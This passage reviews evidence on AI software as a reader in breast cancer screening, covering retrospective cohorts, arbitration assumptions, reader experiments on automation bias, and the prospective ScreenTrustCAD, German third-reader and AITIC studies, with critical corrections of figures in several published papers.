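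Kühl and colleagues tested Lunit's product on almost the same mammograms and found no clear difference in sensitivity at matched specificity (62.6% for the AI, 63.5% for the first readers). However, the AI and the first readers found different cancers. The AI found 1,156 of the cancers detected at screening and 117 interval cancers, while the first readers found 1,252 and 39. The AI and the first reader disagreed on about 23% of all cancers, so pairing them could be useful even if neither is better than the other.

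The results elsewhere were mostly less favourable to AI on its own. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) tested Transpara on 122,969 Norwegian examinations. When set to recall as many women as double reading had, Transpara found 4.5 of the 6.1 cancers per 1,000 that the radiologists had detected. At the three British centres in the study by Sharma and colleagues, the AI matched the first readers' sensitivity fairly closely but cleared only 89–90% of healthy women, while the readers cleared 95–97%. In Hungary, however, the same software had higher sensitivity and specificity than the first reader. Ciurescu and colleagues report that Marinovich and colleagues (2023) found an AUC of 0.83 for AI and 0.93 for radiologists in Western Australia.

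The NHS result differs from the others partly because the studies defined cancer differently. Next-round cancers make up 39% of the cancers counted in the NHS study, and neither Danish study included them in its main analysis. When Elhakim and colleagues added next-round cancers and those diagnosed up to seven years later, the AI's sensitivity exceeded the first reader's at both thresholds.

### AI paired with one reader

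In several large cohorts, the AI and one human reader together found slightly fewer cancers than double reading. Sossavi and colleagues report the figures for two studies, Marinovich and colleagues and Dahlblom and colleagues (2023). Dahlblom and colleagues used 14,772 examinations from Malmö, Sweden, done with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices through the breast.

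| Cohort | Cancers per 1,000, AI and one reader | Cancers per 1,000, two readers | Recall, AI and one reader | Recall, two readers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sharma and colleagues, Britain | 8.6 | 8.8 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Sharma and colleagues, Hungary | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Larsen and colleagues, Norway | 5.9 | 6.1 | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Elhakim and colleagues, Denmark, matched specificity, screen-detected cancers only | 5.48 | 5.74 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
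| Marinovich and colleagues, Western Australia | 6.37 | 6.97 | 3.14% | 3.38% |
| Dahlblom and colleagues, Sweden | 8.12 | 8.60 | 3.80% | 3.60% |

The biggest shortfall in cancers detected was in Western Australia, where the AI and one reader found 694 cancers and double reading found 760. Recalls also fell, from 3,684 to 3,417. That is about four fewer recalls for each additional cancer missed, which is a poor trade-off for a screening programme.

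In the Swedish study, the pair found 120 cancers and double reading found 127. The difference was statistically significant, with exactly the P value (0.016) that seven losses and no gains would produce. The figures are consistent with a comparison in which the AI could miss cancers that double reading had found but could not add any. They are good evidence that the pair would have missed some of those cancers, but they don't show whether it would have found others.

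In the original Danish paper, the AI at matched specificity found 1,413 cancers and double reading found 1,479, or 5.48 and 5.74 per 1,000. Sossavi and colleagues incorrectly list the AI's rate as 5.13. These counts again include only cancers that double reading had found. When Elhakim and colleagues included interval cancers, the AI and one reader found 1,522 cancers and double reading found 1,509, a difference that could easily be chance.

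### Arbitrations that never happened

If both original readers judged a woman's mammograms normal and the AI now flags them, a real programme would send her case to arbitration. The records contain no arbitration decision for her, so researchers have to assume one. That assumption largely determines whether AI appears to find more cancers or fewer.

Sharma and colleagues used the original second reader's verdict whenever there had been no arbitration. If both original readers had said "normal", the AI was therefore automatically overruled. Of the 111 interval cancers that the AI flagged, the simulation counted only 27 as found. The same rule cancels the AI's false alarms, which helps explain why recalls in Britain stayed at 3.8% although the AI flagged about one healthy woman in ten. Sharma and colleagues regard their detection figures as a lower limit. Marinovich and colleagues used the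 same rule, which may also explain part of their shortfall. Sossavi and colleagues cite later work by that Australian group showing that reconstructed arbitration understates both detection and recalls.

The Norwegian researchers did not try to predict such decisions. They counted a woman as recalled only if the programme had actually recalled her, so the apparent drop from 3.2% to 2.7% is not evidence that AI would reduce recalls. They separately reported how many interval cancers would have reached a consensus meeting. If the radiologists there had recognised every one, detection would have risen from 5.9 to 6.5 per 1,000, above the 6.1 for double reading. Larsen and colleagues treat 6.5 as a maximum because some of those tumours could not have been visible.

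Elhakim and colleagues instead simulated an arbitrator who was as accurate as the real Danish ones. Kühl and colleagues show that, in records for almost the same women, arbitrators recalled 91.2% of the women with cancer whose cases they reviewed and cleared 52.5% of those without. But at least one human reader had already seen something suspicious in those cases. An arbitrator would probably agree less often with an AI that had flagged a cancer neither human reader could see. The simulation therefore probably overestimates how many interval cancers the pair would detect, whereas the rule used by Sharma and colleagues underestimates the number.

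Kelly and colleagues also estimated that replacing the second reader with Google's system would raise cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. However, these figures count cancers flagged by either reader before arbitration. The AI paired with one human flagged 231 cancers that two humans had not, and missed 40 that two humans had flagged. An arbitrator could still have dismissed any of the 231, and experiments are needed to show how real arbitrators treat such cases.

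Workload estimates are less sensitive to these assumptions because they depend mainly on how often the AI and the reader disagree. In the NHS study, arbitrations rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408, but total reading time still fell by 32%. Sharma and colleagues found a much larger increase, from 3.3% of examinations to 12.3%, and estimated that human work would fall by 30–45%, depending on how long an arbitration takes. Sossavi and colleagues found that arbitrations roughly quadrupled in Western Australia. In services where only senior radiologists may arbitrate, other readers would have less work but the senior radiologists would have more.

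### Thresholds and the choice of reader to replace

The AI is easier to compare with human readers when its threshold is set to match their performance. If specificity is equal, for example, a difference in sensitivity means that one finds more cancers with the same number of false alarms. The Danish comparison tested Transpara as a replacement for the first reader, using thresholds of 9.57 and 9.71 on a scale that runs to 10.

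| | Sensitivity | Recall rate | Arbitration rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Double reading | 73.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| AI matched on specificity (9.71) | 74.6% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| AI matched on sensitivity (9.57) | 76.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

The lower threshold found 33 more cancers than the higher one but led to roughly 1,700 more recalls, or about 50 for each additional cancer. With the same software, AI appeared to change only the number of arbitrations at the higher threshold (middle row), but to find more cancers and recall more healthy women at the lower one (bottom row). Elhakim and colleagues judged that only the higher threshold would reliably reduce the staff's workload.

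The Danish researchers could match the readers so closely because they chose both thresholds using the same mammograms they then tested, which no working programme could do. In the NHS study, Kelly and colleagues chose the thresholds using separate, earlier cases and favoured sensitivity. They later found that setting the thresholds to match human specificity could have reduced false alarms while keeping detection competitive.

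The result also depends on which human the AI replaces. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, tested Lunit's product in place of each reader on the Danish records. More than half of the first readings came from radiologists with under five years' experience, while two-thirds of the second readings came from people with at least ten. Detection was 6.09 per 1,000 when the AI replaced the first reader, against 6.03 for double reading. It fell to 5.91 when the AI replaced the more experienced second reader, and the loss of sensitivity was statistically significant. Most other studies kept the first reader and did not report how experienced the readers were, so part of the variation between countries may reflect the experience of the remaining reader.

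### Pooled estimates

Sossavi and colleagues pooled six studies in which AI replaced one reader, five based on past records and one prospective. Compared with double reading, the ratio of cancers detected was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.05), which is compatible with anything from 8% fewer cancers to 5% more. The ratio for recalls was 1.12 (0.90 to 1.39), compatible with anything from 10% fewer recalls to 39% more. When they pooled studies of triage, detection was similar (1.02) and recalls were 11% lower.

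The recall results differ too much for an average to mean much. In a Munich study, every woman flagged by either the AI or the human reader was recalled without arbitration. The recall rate almost doubled, from 13.4% to 25.4%, and no additional cancers were found. A programme that keeps arbitration should not expect a similar result.

Two of the pooled figures are also wrong. For the study by Sharma and colleagues, Sossavi and colleagues entered 2,683 cancers found with AI and 2,792 without. In the original paper, both numbers are totals of known cancers, one from a table and the other from the text. Sossavi and colleagues also entered a recall rate of 2.8% for both methods, which is the rate in Nottingham alone. Across all the sites, recalls fell from about 5.4% to 5.0%. For the Danish cohort, they counted only cancers found at screening, which excludes any gain from interval cancers. Correcting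 these entries would raise the detection ratio a little and lower the recall ratio, but it would not remove the uncertainty, which comes mostly from differences in thresholds and arbitration rules.

The review covered only articles in the PubMed database from January 2017 to January 2024, so it includes neither the NHS study nor the 2024 Danish comparison. The newer meta-analysis by Ciurescu and colleagues, published in September 2026, covers literature up to the end of 2025. It excludes simulations, so it doesn't update the estimate for an AI paired with one reader on past records. For AI alone, it pools nine studies and reports a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. Three of the nine set the AI's threshold to match human specificity, two tuned it on the test data and four used a setting built into the product, so the average combines quite different tests.

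The researchers published their data and code. When they checked their own selection of studies, they found that their first pass had caught only 75% of the eligible studies in their search results, and they added those it had missed. They rate the certainty of the accuracy findings as very low. Accuracy did not measurably improve between 2019 and 2025. Based on the spread of results, they estimate that the AUC in a new screening programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

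## Experiments on how human readers respond to an AI reader

Researchers cannot tell from past records how arbitrators would treat cancers that only an AI flags, such as those Kelly and colleagues counted in NHS data, so they have to show such cases to real readers.

### Arbitration with AI as the second reader

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment using the records of women screened at two London centres. They excluded women whose mammograms Google's system could not process and a few with unclear records, leaving 45,602. Each case went through two versions of double reading, one using the decisions of the two original readers and the other pairing the first reader's decision with the AI's. Whenever a case met the centre's rule for arbitration, a pair of readers made a new decision on whether to recall the woman. Working in changing pairs, 22 readers settled 8,732 cases.

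These readers had 13.5 years of experience on average, but only one had used AI before. Their training consisted of a ten-minute video, 100 example cases and a short pilot. In each AI case they looked at the woman's current and earlier mammograms, then at the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. They did not see the AI's scores, so a box just above the threshold looked the same as one with a very high score. The same people also arbitrated the cases from the two human readers, so any effect of working in a study rather than in the clinic applied to both versions.

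| After arbitration | Two humans | AI and one human |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity (39 months) | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Recall rate | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

With AI, the readers found 356 of the 723 cancers, nine more than with two humans, a difference that could easily be chance. The worst plausible loss of sensitivity was 0.7 percentage points, so the result did not depend on the generous five-point margin. Specificity was at least as good as with two humans.

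The researchers saw no notable differences between groups of women, though most groups had too few cancers for a firm answer. On Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI, based on only 35 cancers. Siemens machines make up 16% of those in the NHS programme but produced 0.9% of the images used to train the system.

The effect on workload depended on the arbitration rule. At the first centre, which arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The second centre already arbitrated every recall, so arbitrations rose by only 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. Recalls fell only at the first centre, from 4.3% to 3.7%. One likely reason is that two human readers who agreed there could recall a woman without further review, whereas the AI disagreed with the first reader more often, so more cases went to arbitration.

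Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, or 40% overall. These percentages divide the time saved by the time originally spent on ordinary readings alone. If the original total also includes arbitration, with each case counted as five readings, the same counts give a saving of about 34%. Adding the women whose mammograms the AI could not process lowers it to about 31%.

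### How the AI's advantage disappeared

Of the cancers that surfaced later, the AI and the first reader together had flagged many more before arbitration than two human readers had. The table shows the share of cancers that at least one reader flagged and the share still flagged after arbitration.

| Cancers | Number | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | AI and one human, before | AI and one human, after |
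|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Found at the original screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

The AI and the first reader flagged 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, while two human readers flagged 51. After arbitration, 31 and 21 of these, respectively, were still flagged, so the difference shrank from 73 cancers to 10. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection. Kelly and colleagues had projected a rise in cancer detection of at least 17.7%, but they counted flags before arbitration. In this experiment, the rise after arbitration was under 3%.

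Arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The researchers knew where the tumour was in 84 of the women, so they could check whether the AI had marked it.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---:|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
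| The cancer, plus other areas | 20 |
| One of several cancers | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In 36 women, the AI was right that there was cancer but marked the wrong place, and the arbitrators overruled it. In the other 48, the mark was at least partly correct. If the arbitrators had accepted all 48, sensitivity would have risen from 49.2% to about 56%. False marks may have distracted them, since the overruled cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer.

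Earlier mammograms probably contributed too. About three-quarters of the overruled cases had one, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration with AI. The arbitrators knew that the AI had not seen these older images. They said the earlier mammogram had changed their decision in roughly two-thirds of the overruled cases that had one, only slightly more than the 60% among all arbitrated cases that had one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that readers in GEMINI, a study in a working clinic, also dismissed over half of the AI's additional flags after checking earlier mammograms.

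Distrust of the AI may explain only some of the cancers dismissed at arbitration. In a survey after the experiment, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 said it marked too many calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are often harmless. But arbitrators also dismissed 30 of the 51 interval and next-round cancers that two humans had flagged (59%). They dismissed about 80 of 105 that the AI had flagged (76%), as estimated from the published percentages. Misplaced marks could account for much of that gap.

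The arbitrators also had good reason to be strict. Only 584 of the 8,732 cases involved cancer. They overruled the AI for 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, or about 25 for each cancer they wrongly dismissed. Telling them to defer to the AI more often would bring back many of those false alarms.

An earlier Japanese experiment had a different result. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography* (2024), Nakai and colleagues had five pairs of readers assess 278 women, 90 of whom had cancer. Replacing the second reader with AI raised sensitivity by 7.6 percentage points and lowered specificity by 3.4. The high proportion of women with cancer may have made the readers more willing to accept a flag. Warren and colleagues add that the Japanese readers also used ultrasound and a different arbitration process, so the gain is a poor guide to results in Britain.

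### AI as the first reader, with its identity shown or hidden

Warren and colleagues could not hide which cases involved AI, so they could not tell whether readers were responding to the marks or to their source. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, randomised that information. They used mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, with 95 cancers among them. Five radiologists and a commercial system, Breast-SlimView, each served as first reader. Four other radiologists then read every case with the first reader's marks visible, and could accept, remove or add marks.

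Each second reader was randomly assigned to see marks from either the AI or a radiologist, and to be told or not told the source. All marks appeared as identical boxes. The second reader's decision was final, with no arbitration. The experiment therefore tests how a person responds to an AI's opinion, but it is not a full trial of AI as an independent reader.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first reading | Specificity, first reading | Sensitivity, final | Specificity, final |
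|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | 83.6% | 71.5% | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 84.5% | 90.7% | 83.6% |

The paper's abstract mistakenly reports the final results with AI as the AI's own accuracy. The AI alone was much less specific than the radiologists, and the second readers made up only part of the difference. At ordinary screening's cancer rate of 0.6%, the researchers estimate there would be 208 recalls per 1,000 women after an AI first reading and 168 after a human one, both several times higher than in a normal programme.

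More surprisingly, a second reader added 6.4 points to a radiologist's sensitivity but only 1.6 to the AI's, although the AI and the radiologists started almost level. This is partly because second readers removed a correct AI mark and missed the cancer in 13 readings, but never did this to a radiologist's correct mark. In six of the 13, the second reader had not been told that the mark came from AI, so open prejudice against the software cannot explain those six. Most of the missed tumours were small or faint, and Sossavi and colleagues suggest that false marks elsewhere or badly fitting boxes may have put the readers off.

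Second readers also corrected the AI's mistakes more readily than a colleague's. When the researchers adjusted for whether the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a colleague's. They interpret this as healthy scepticism, but the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, and the statistical model did not adjust for how obvious a mistake was. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

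Telling second readers whether an AI or a human had read first raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. The abstract attributes this to learning that the first reader was AI. But judging by the numbers behind the statistical test, the comparison combines AI and human first readers. Disclosure seems to have made readers more careful in general, and the experiment does not establish that the word "AI" caused the increase. Readers also lacked the women's earlier mammograms, which probably led to more false alarms than in a clinic.

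### Following a wrong verdict

A reader who trusts the software too much may accept a false alarm, or may stop looking because the software has found nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with the task, how a system presents its output and how accountable the user is. Experiments on mammography show large effects, but in most, researchers deliberately included many wrong AI verdicts.

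Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories of suspicion with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and they were more likely than the very experienced to follow the supposed AI towards a higher level of suspicion.

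These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so the gap includes any help from the good advice as well as the harm from the bad. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying them directly to practice, because the software was simulated. Choosing an exact category is harder than deciding whether to recall a woman, and a wrong category does not always change that decision. Still, the effect was smaller among more experienced readers but did not disappear.

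In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten NHS readers on 60 cases, first without AI and then six weeks later with a real product, Lunit's. They deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women in whom it had marked something. For the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations, or pauses of the gaze, in those cases (0.44 per second against 0.47).

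Readers did better on the false alarms with AI, as median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) takes this as a sign that radiologists handle false alarms well. Another explanation is that the marks themselves reassured readers. The software showed any area scoring at least 10 out of 100, along with its score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one healthy woman's images, on which the AI's highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on their own, but only two did so with AI. A reader who was already suspicious could have taken a score of 35 as reassurance. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmful form of this effect, in which a radiologist drops a justified concern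 because the software gives the area a low score.

Taib and colleagues' experiment cannot show how many cancers a clinic would miss this way. The researchers chose the 40 cancers in the test to include 14 that the AI had missed. Few of the readers had much experience with AI, and all of them did the unaided round first.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used the same product but did not select cases by the AI's mistakes. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, double-read the mammograms of 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer. They read the mammograms and held consensus discussions first without AI and then with it.

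| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and caught 16 they had previously missed. Seeing the AI's result led them to change a reading from suspicious to normal 168 times, 57 of them wrongly, and from normal to suspicious six times. The radiologists were most easily swayed when the signs of cancer were faint or their initial suspicion was mild.

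Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish between a shift towards the AI's balance of missed cancers and false alarms, which can be useful if that balance is a good one, and an increase in mistakes of any kind because readers rely on bad advice. Their results mainly fit a shift in balance. Without AI, the radiologists had become so alert to cancer that they recalled a third of the healthy women. With advice from the AI, which had a threshold meant for ordinary screening, they recalled fewer. Radiologists in a clinic already recall few healthy women, so AI would have less room to reduce those recalls.

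AI can also help readers who see its marks. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This helps when the marks are correct, but could make readers more likely to miss a cancer outside them. The overall benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong in ordinary use, which cannot be measured in experiments that deliberately include many AI errors.

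### Too much trust and too little

Trusting the AI too much or too little can lead to a missed cancer. A reader may pass a woman with cancer as normal because the AI did not flag her mammogram, or may dismiss a correct flag. The Swedish radiologists deferred to the AI mostly when its result was reassuring. In London, the arbitrators rejected most of the AI's flags for cancers that were found later.

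The London results allow a rough test of whether the same arbitrators made both mistakes. By subtraction from the published figures, about 17 of the cancers found at the original screening were flagged by the first reader but not by the AI. Arbitrators dismissed about 11 of the 17. They may have been reassured that the AI had not flagged them, or those cancers may have been especially hard to see. Overall, arbitrators dismissed almost the same number of the cancers found at the original screening with two human readers (26) as with AI (24), so any over-trust did not make the programme noticeably worse.

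Radiologists also appeared to under-trust AI in real consensus meetings in Stockholm. They recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by AI and 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist, even though cancer was far more common among those recalled after an AI flag, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*.

Which of these mistakes people can make depends on when they see the AI's verdict. If the first reader decides before seeing it, as in the London experiment, the AI cannot weaken that reader's search, and automation bias can affect only arbitration. Showing the verdict earlier would expose both decisions to that bias and make the two readings less independent. To improve arbitration, Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box and the kind of abnormality the AI has detected, training readers on the outcomes of past cases, and developing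 software that uses earlier mammograms. They did not test whether these changes would keep any of the 93 cancers from being missed.

None of the decisions in these experiments affected a patient, and most readers had little experience with the tool. With practice, they might learn which flags deserve attention, but they might also come to rely on the AI too much. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced readers who are used to a reliable system may not notice when a software update to the AI or the mammography machine makes the AI less accurate. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of mammograms that represents its own population.

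## Prospective studies in which AI counts as a reader

In a prospective study, the AI reads mammograms during live screening, and the readers' decisions affect patients' care. Radiologists can recall a woman whom only the AI has flagged and test her for cancer, which is impossible in a study that uses old records.

### ScreenTrustCAD in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study that tested AI as an independent reader at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. The study covered 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 who attended screening between April 2021 and June 2022. It excluded women with breast implants because the software had not been validated for them.

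The researchers used Lunit INSIGHT MMG because it had come first when Salim and colleagues compared three products in 2020. It must therefore be the product anonymized as AI-1 in that comparison. Before their own study began, the researchers fixed the threshold at a score of 53.4, using 6,625 older examinations from Sankt Göran and another Stockholm hospital. At that score, the AI and one radiologist together would have found 2% more cancers than two radiologists. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs but had no role in the design or analysis.

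Two of the hospital's 11 breast radiologists and the AI read each mammogram. Neither radiologist saw the other's verdict or the AI's. If any of the three flagged it, the case went to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's score and the areas it had outlined. Recalled women had more imaging, followed by a biopsy if the suspicion remained.

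The researchers recorded each reader's verdict separately, so they could later work out which women each combination of readers would have sent to the meeting and what had happened to those women. When they paired AI with one radiologist, they always used the first reader's verdict.

| Who read first | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 | 4.5 |
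| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 | 4.7 |
| AI alone | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 | 4.4 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 | 4.8 |

The researchers had decided in advance to call a combination non-inferior if it found at most 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists. They based this margin on an earlier finding that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. The margin is large. If two radiologists found 250 cancers, a combination could find 37 fewer and still be non-inferior. The results would have met a much narrower margin. The AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). AI alone found 2% fewer, and its worst plausible result was 7% fewer, or about 17 cancers.

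The pair gained 11 cancers overall because only the AI flagged 19 and only the second radiologist flagged eight. Five of the 11 were invasive and six were confined to the ducts, so overdiagnosis may account for part of the gain, though the numbers are too small to tell. The AI marked the right place in all 19 women whose cancer only it had flagged, but this is limited evidence that it locates cancers accurately, because the consensus meeting would probably have dismissed most flags with a badly placed mark.

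Consensus meetings rose by 21% when AI replaced the second radiologist, almost the same increase as at the London centre that already arbitrated every recall. Recalls nevertheless fell by 4%, because most of the AI's additional flags were dismissed at consensus. Warren and colleagues assumed that each consensus case takes as much time as five readings. On that assumption, replacing the second radiologist would save about 39% of reading time, and using AI alone would save about 88%. Dembrower and colleagues reported a 100% saving for AI alone because they counted only the initial readings.

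### Why "AI alone" still depended on people

In the third row of the table, AI replaced both initial readers, but radiologists still made every recall decision, so the result doesn't measure the performance of standalone AI. The AI flagged 3,162 women, and radiologists at the consensus meeting cleared 2,301 of them. If every flagged woman had been recalled, the recall rate would have been 5.7%, nearly twice the rate under ordinary double reading.

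The panel at the meeting also knew whether the two radiologists who had read each mammogram had found anything suspicious. It would not have had this information if AI were the only initial reader. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) later grouped the flagged women by which readers had flagged them. This analysis covers 54,991 women, slightly fewer than the main paper.

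| Flagged by | Women | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 |

The panel distrusted the AI's flags and also seems to have trusted colleagues too much. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, the panel recalled more than half, and only nine of the 360 had cancer. The panel cleared 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged, and they had no further tests. Some may have had cancer, since the London arbitrators dismissed about three-quarters of the interval and next-round cancers that the AI had flagged.

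Dembrower and colleagues argue that the study probably underestimates how many cancers AI can find, because the panel was inclined to dismiss an AI flag when neither radiologist had flagged the woman. However, at least one radiologist had also flagged 198 of the 217 cancers that the AI flagged in this analysis, and a panel with only the AI's opinion might have dismissed some of those. The low recall rate may also depend on the radiologists' readings. If the panel had not known that two radiologists had judged the images normal, it might have recalled many more of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

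Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, said in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads". The study supports replacing one of the two initial readers at a hospital with experienced radiologists, where a consensus meeting reviews every flagged exam. Its evidence for replacing both is much weaker because nobody ran screening that way.

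### What pairing cannot show

In a paired study, all the readers examine every woman's mammograms, so nobody can observe how she would have fared with fewer readers. Only the AI flagged the cancers of 19 women. Under ordinary double reading, some of them would probably have developed an interval cancer, others would have been diagnosed at the next screening, and a few might never have been harmed by the tumour. Nobody can determine which outcome each woman would have had, because doctors found all 19 cancers.

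For the same reason, Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that they can never compare interval cancer rates between the four combinations. They planned a 23-month follow-up to estimate sensitivity and to find interval cancers that a reader had flagged but the panel had dismissed. They do not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. A randomised trial can compare interval cancer rates, and MASAI did so for its mix of triage and decision support, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*.

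The figures for two radiologists do not quite represent ordinary double reading either, because the panel could see the AI's score when it discussed a case that only radiologists had flagged. The panel may have dropped a justified suspicion because the score was low, or recalled a woman it would otherwise have cleared because the score was high. Random allocation avoids this problem too, because the comparison group's consensus meetings take place without AI.

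*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller German study with the same design and limits. Two radiologists and the AI system Transpara independently read the mammograms of 15,356 women. Mammograms went to a consensus conference if Transpara gave them its top score of 10 or a radiologist found them suspicious. Of 115 cancers, the AI flagged 102 and the two radiologists flagged 105. There were 424 recalls after an AI flag and 689 after a radiologist's flag. Pairing the AI with one radiologist would have found about 110 cancers, and the difference from double reading could be due to chance. That estimate averages the results of ten readers, so it is less direct than the Stockholm one.

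The pattern in Germany is much the same as in Stockholm, with a different AI product and German radiologists. But in Germany, too, people who knew the AI's scores decided which of the women it flagged to recall.

### AITIC in Córdoba

AITIC, a Spanish trial, used AI to identify mammograms so unlikely to show cancer that no radiologist needed to look at them. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues reported the results in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and applied two strategies to each woman's images.

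In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every mammogram independently and without AI. In the AI strategy, a mammogram with a Transpara score of 7 or lower out of 10 counted as normal without a radiologist reading it, according to the registry text in BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that Córdoba's screening programme has no consensus meeting or arbitration, and either reader can recall a woman.

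| | Standard strategy | AI strategy | Relative change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mammograms read by radiologists | 100% | 36.4% | −63.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% |

The registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, predicted a workload reduction of more than 50% with non-inferior detection and recall. The predictions for workload and detection were correct, but recall failed the non-inferiority test. Allegretto wrongly reports that it passed. The trade-off was still quite good, with about 30 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls, or about seven recalls for each additional cancer. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. A consensus meeting might have prevented some of the additional recalls, as it did in Stockholm.

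Leaving mammograms unread cannot increase the number of cancers found, so the gain must have come from radiologists reading the higher-scoring mammograms with AI support. Knowing that the AI had already removed the low-risk mammograms may also have made them more alert. A programme that used AI only to clear low-risk mammograms, and gave radiologists no help with the rest, should not be expected to find 15% more cancers.

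Nearly all of the increase came from the 17,333 women who had two-dimensional mammograms. Among them, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points, while workload fell by 62.1%. Among the 13,968 women examined with tomosynthesis, workload fell by 65.5% and neither detection nor recall changed significantly. Elías-Cabot and colleagues want more research on AI for tomosynthesis. Their results suggest that AI can reduce workload with tomosynthesis, but give little reason to expect it to detect more cancers.

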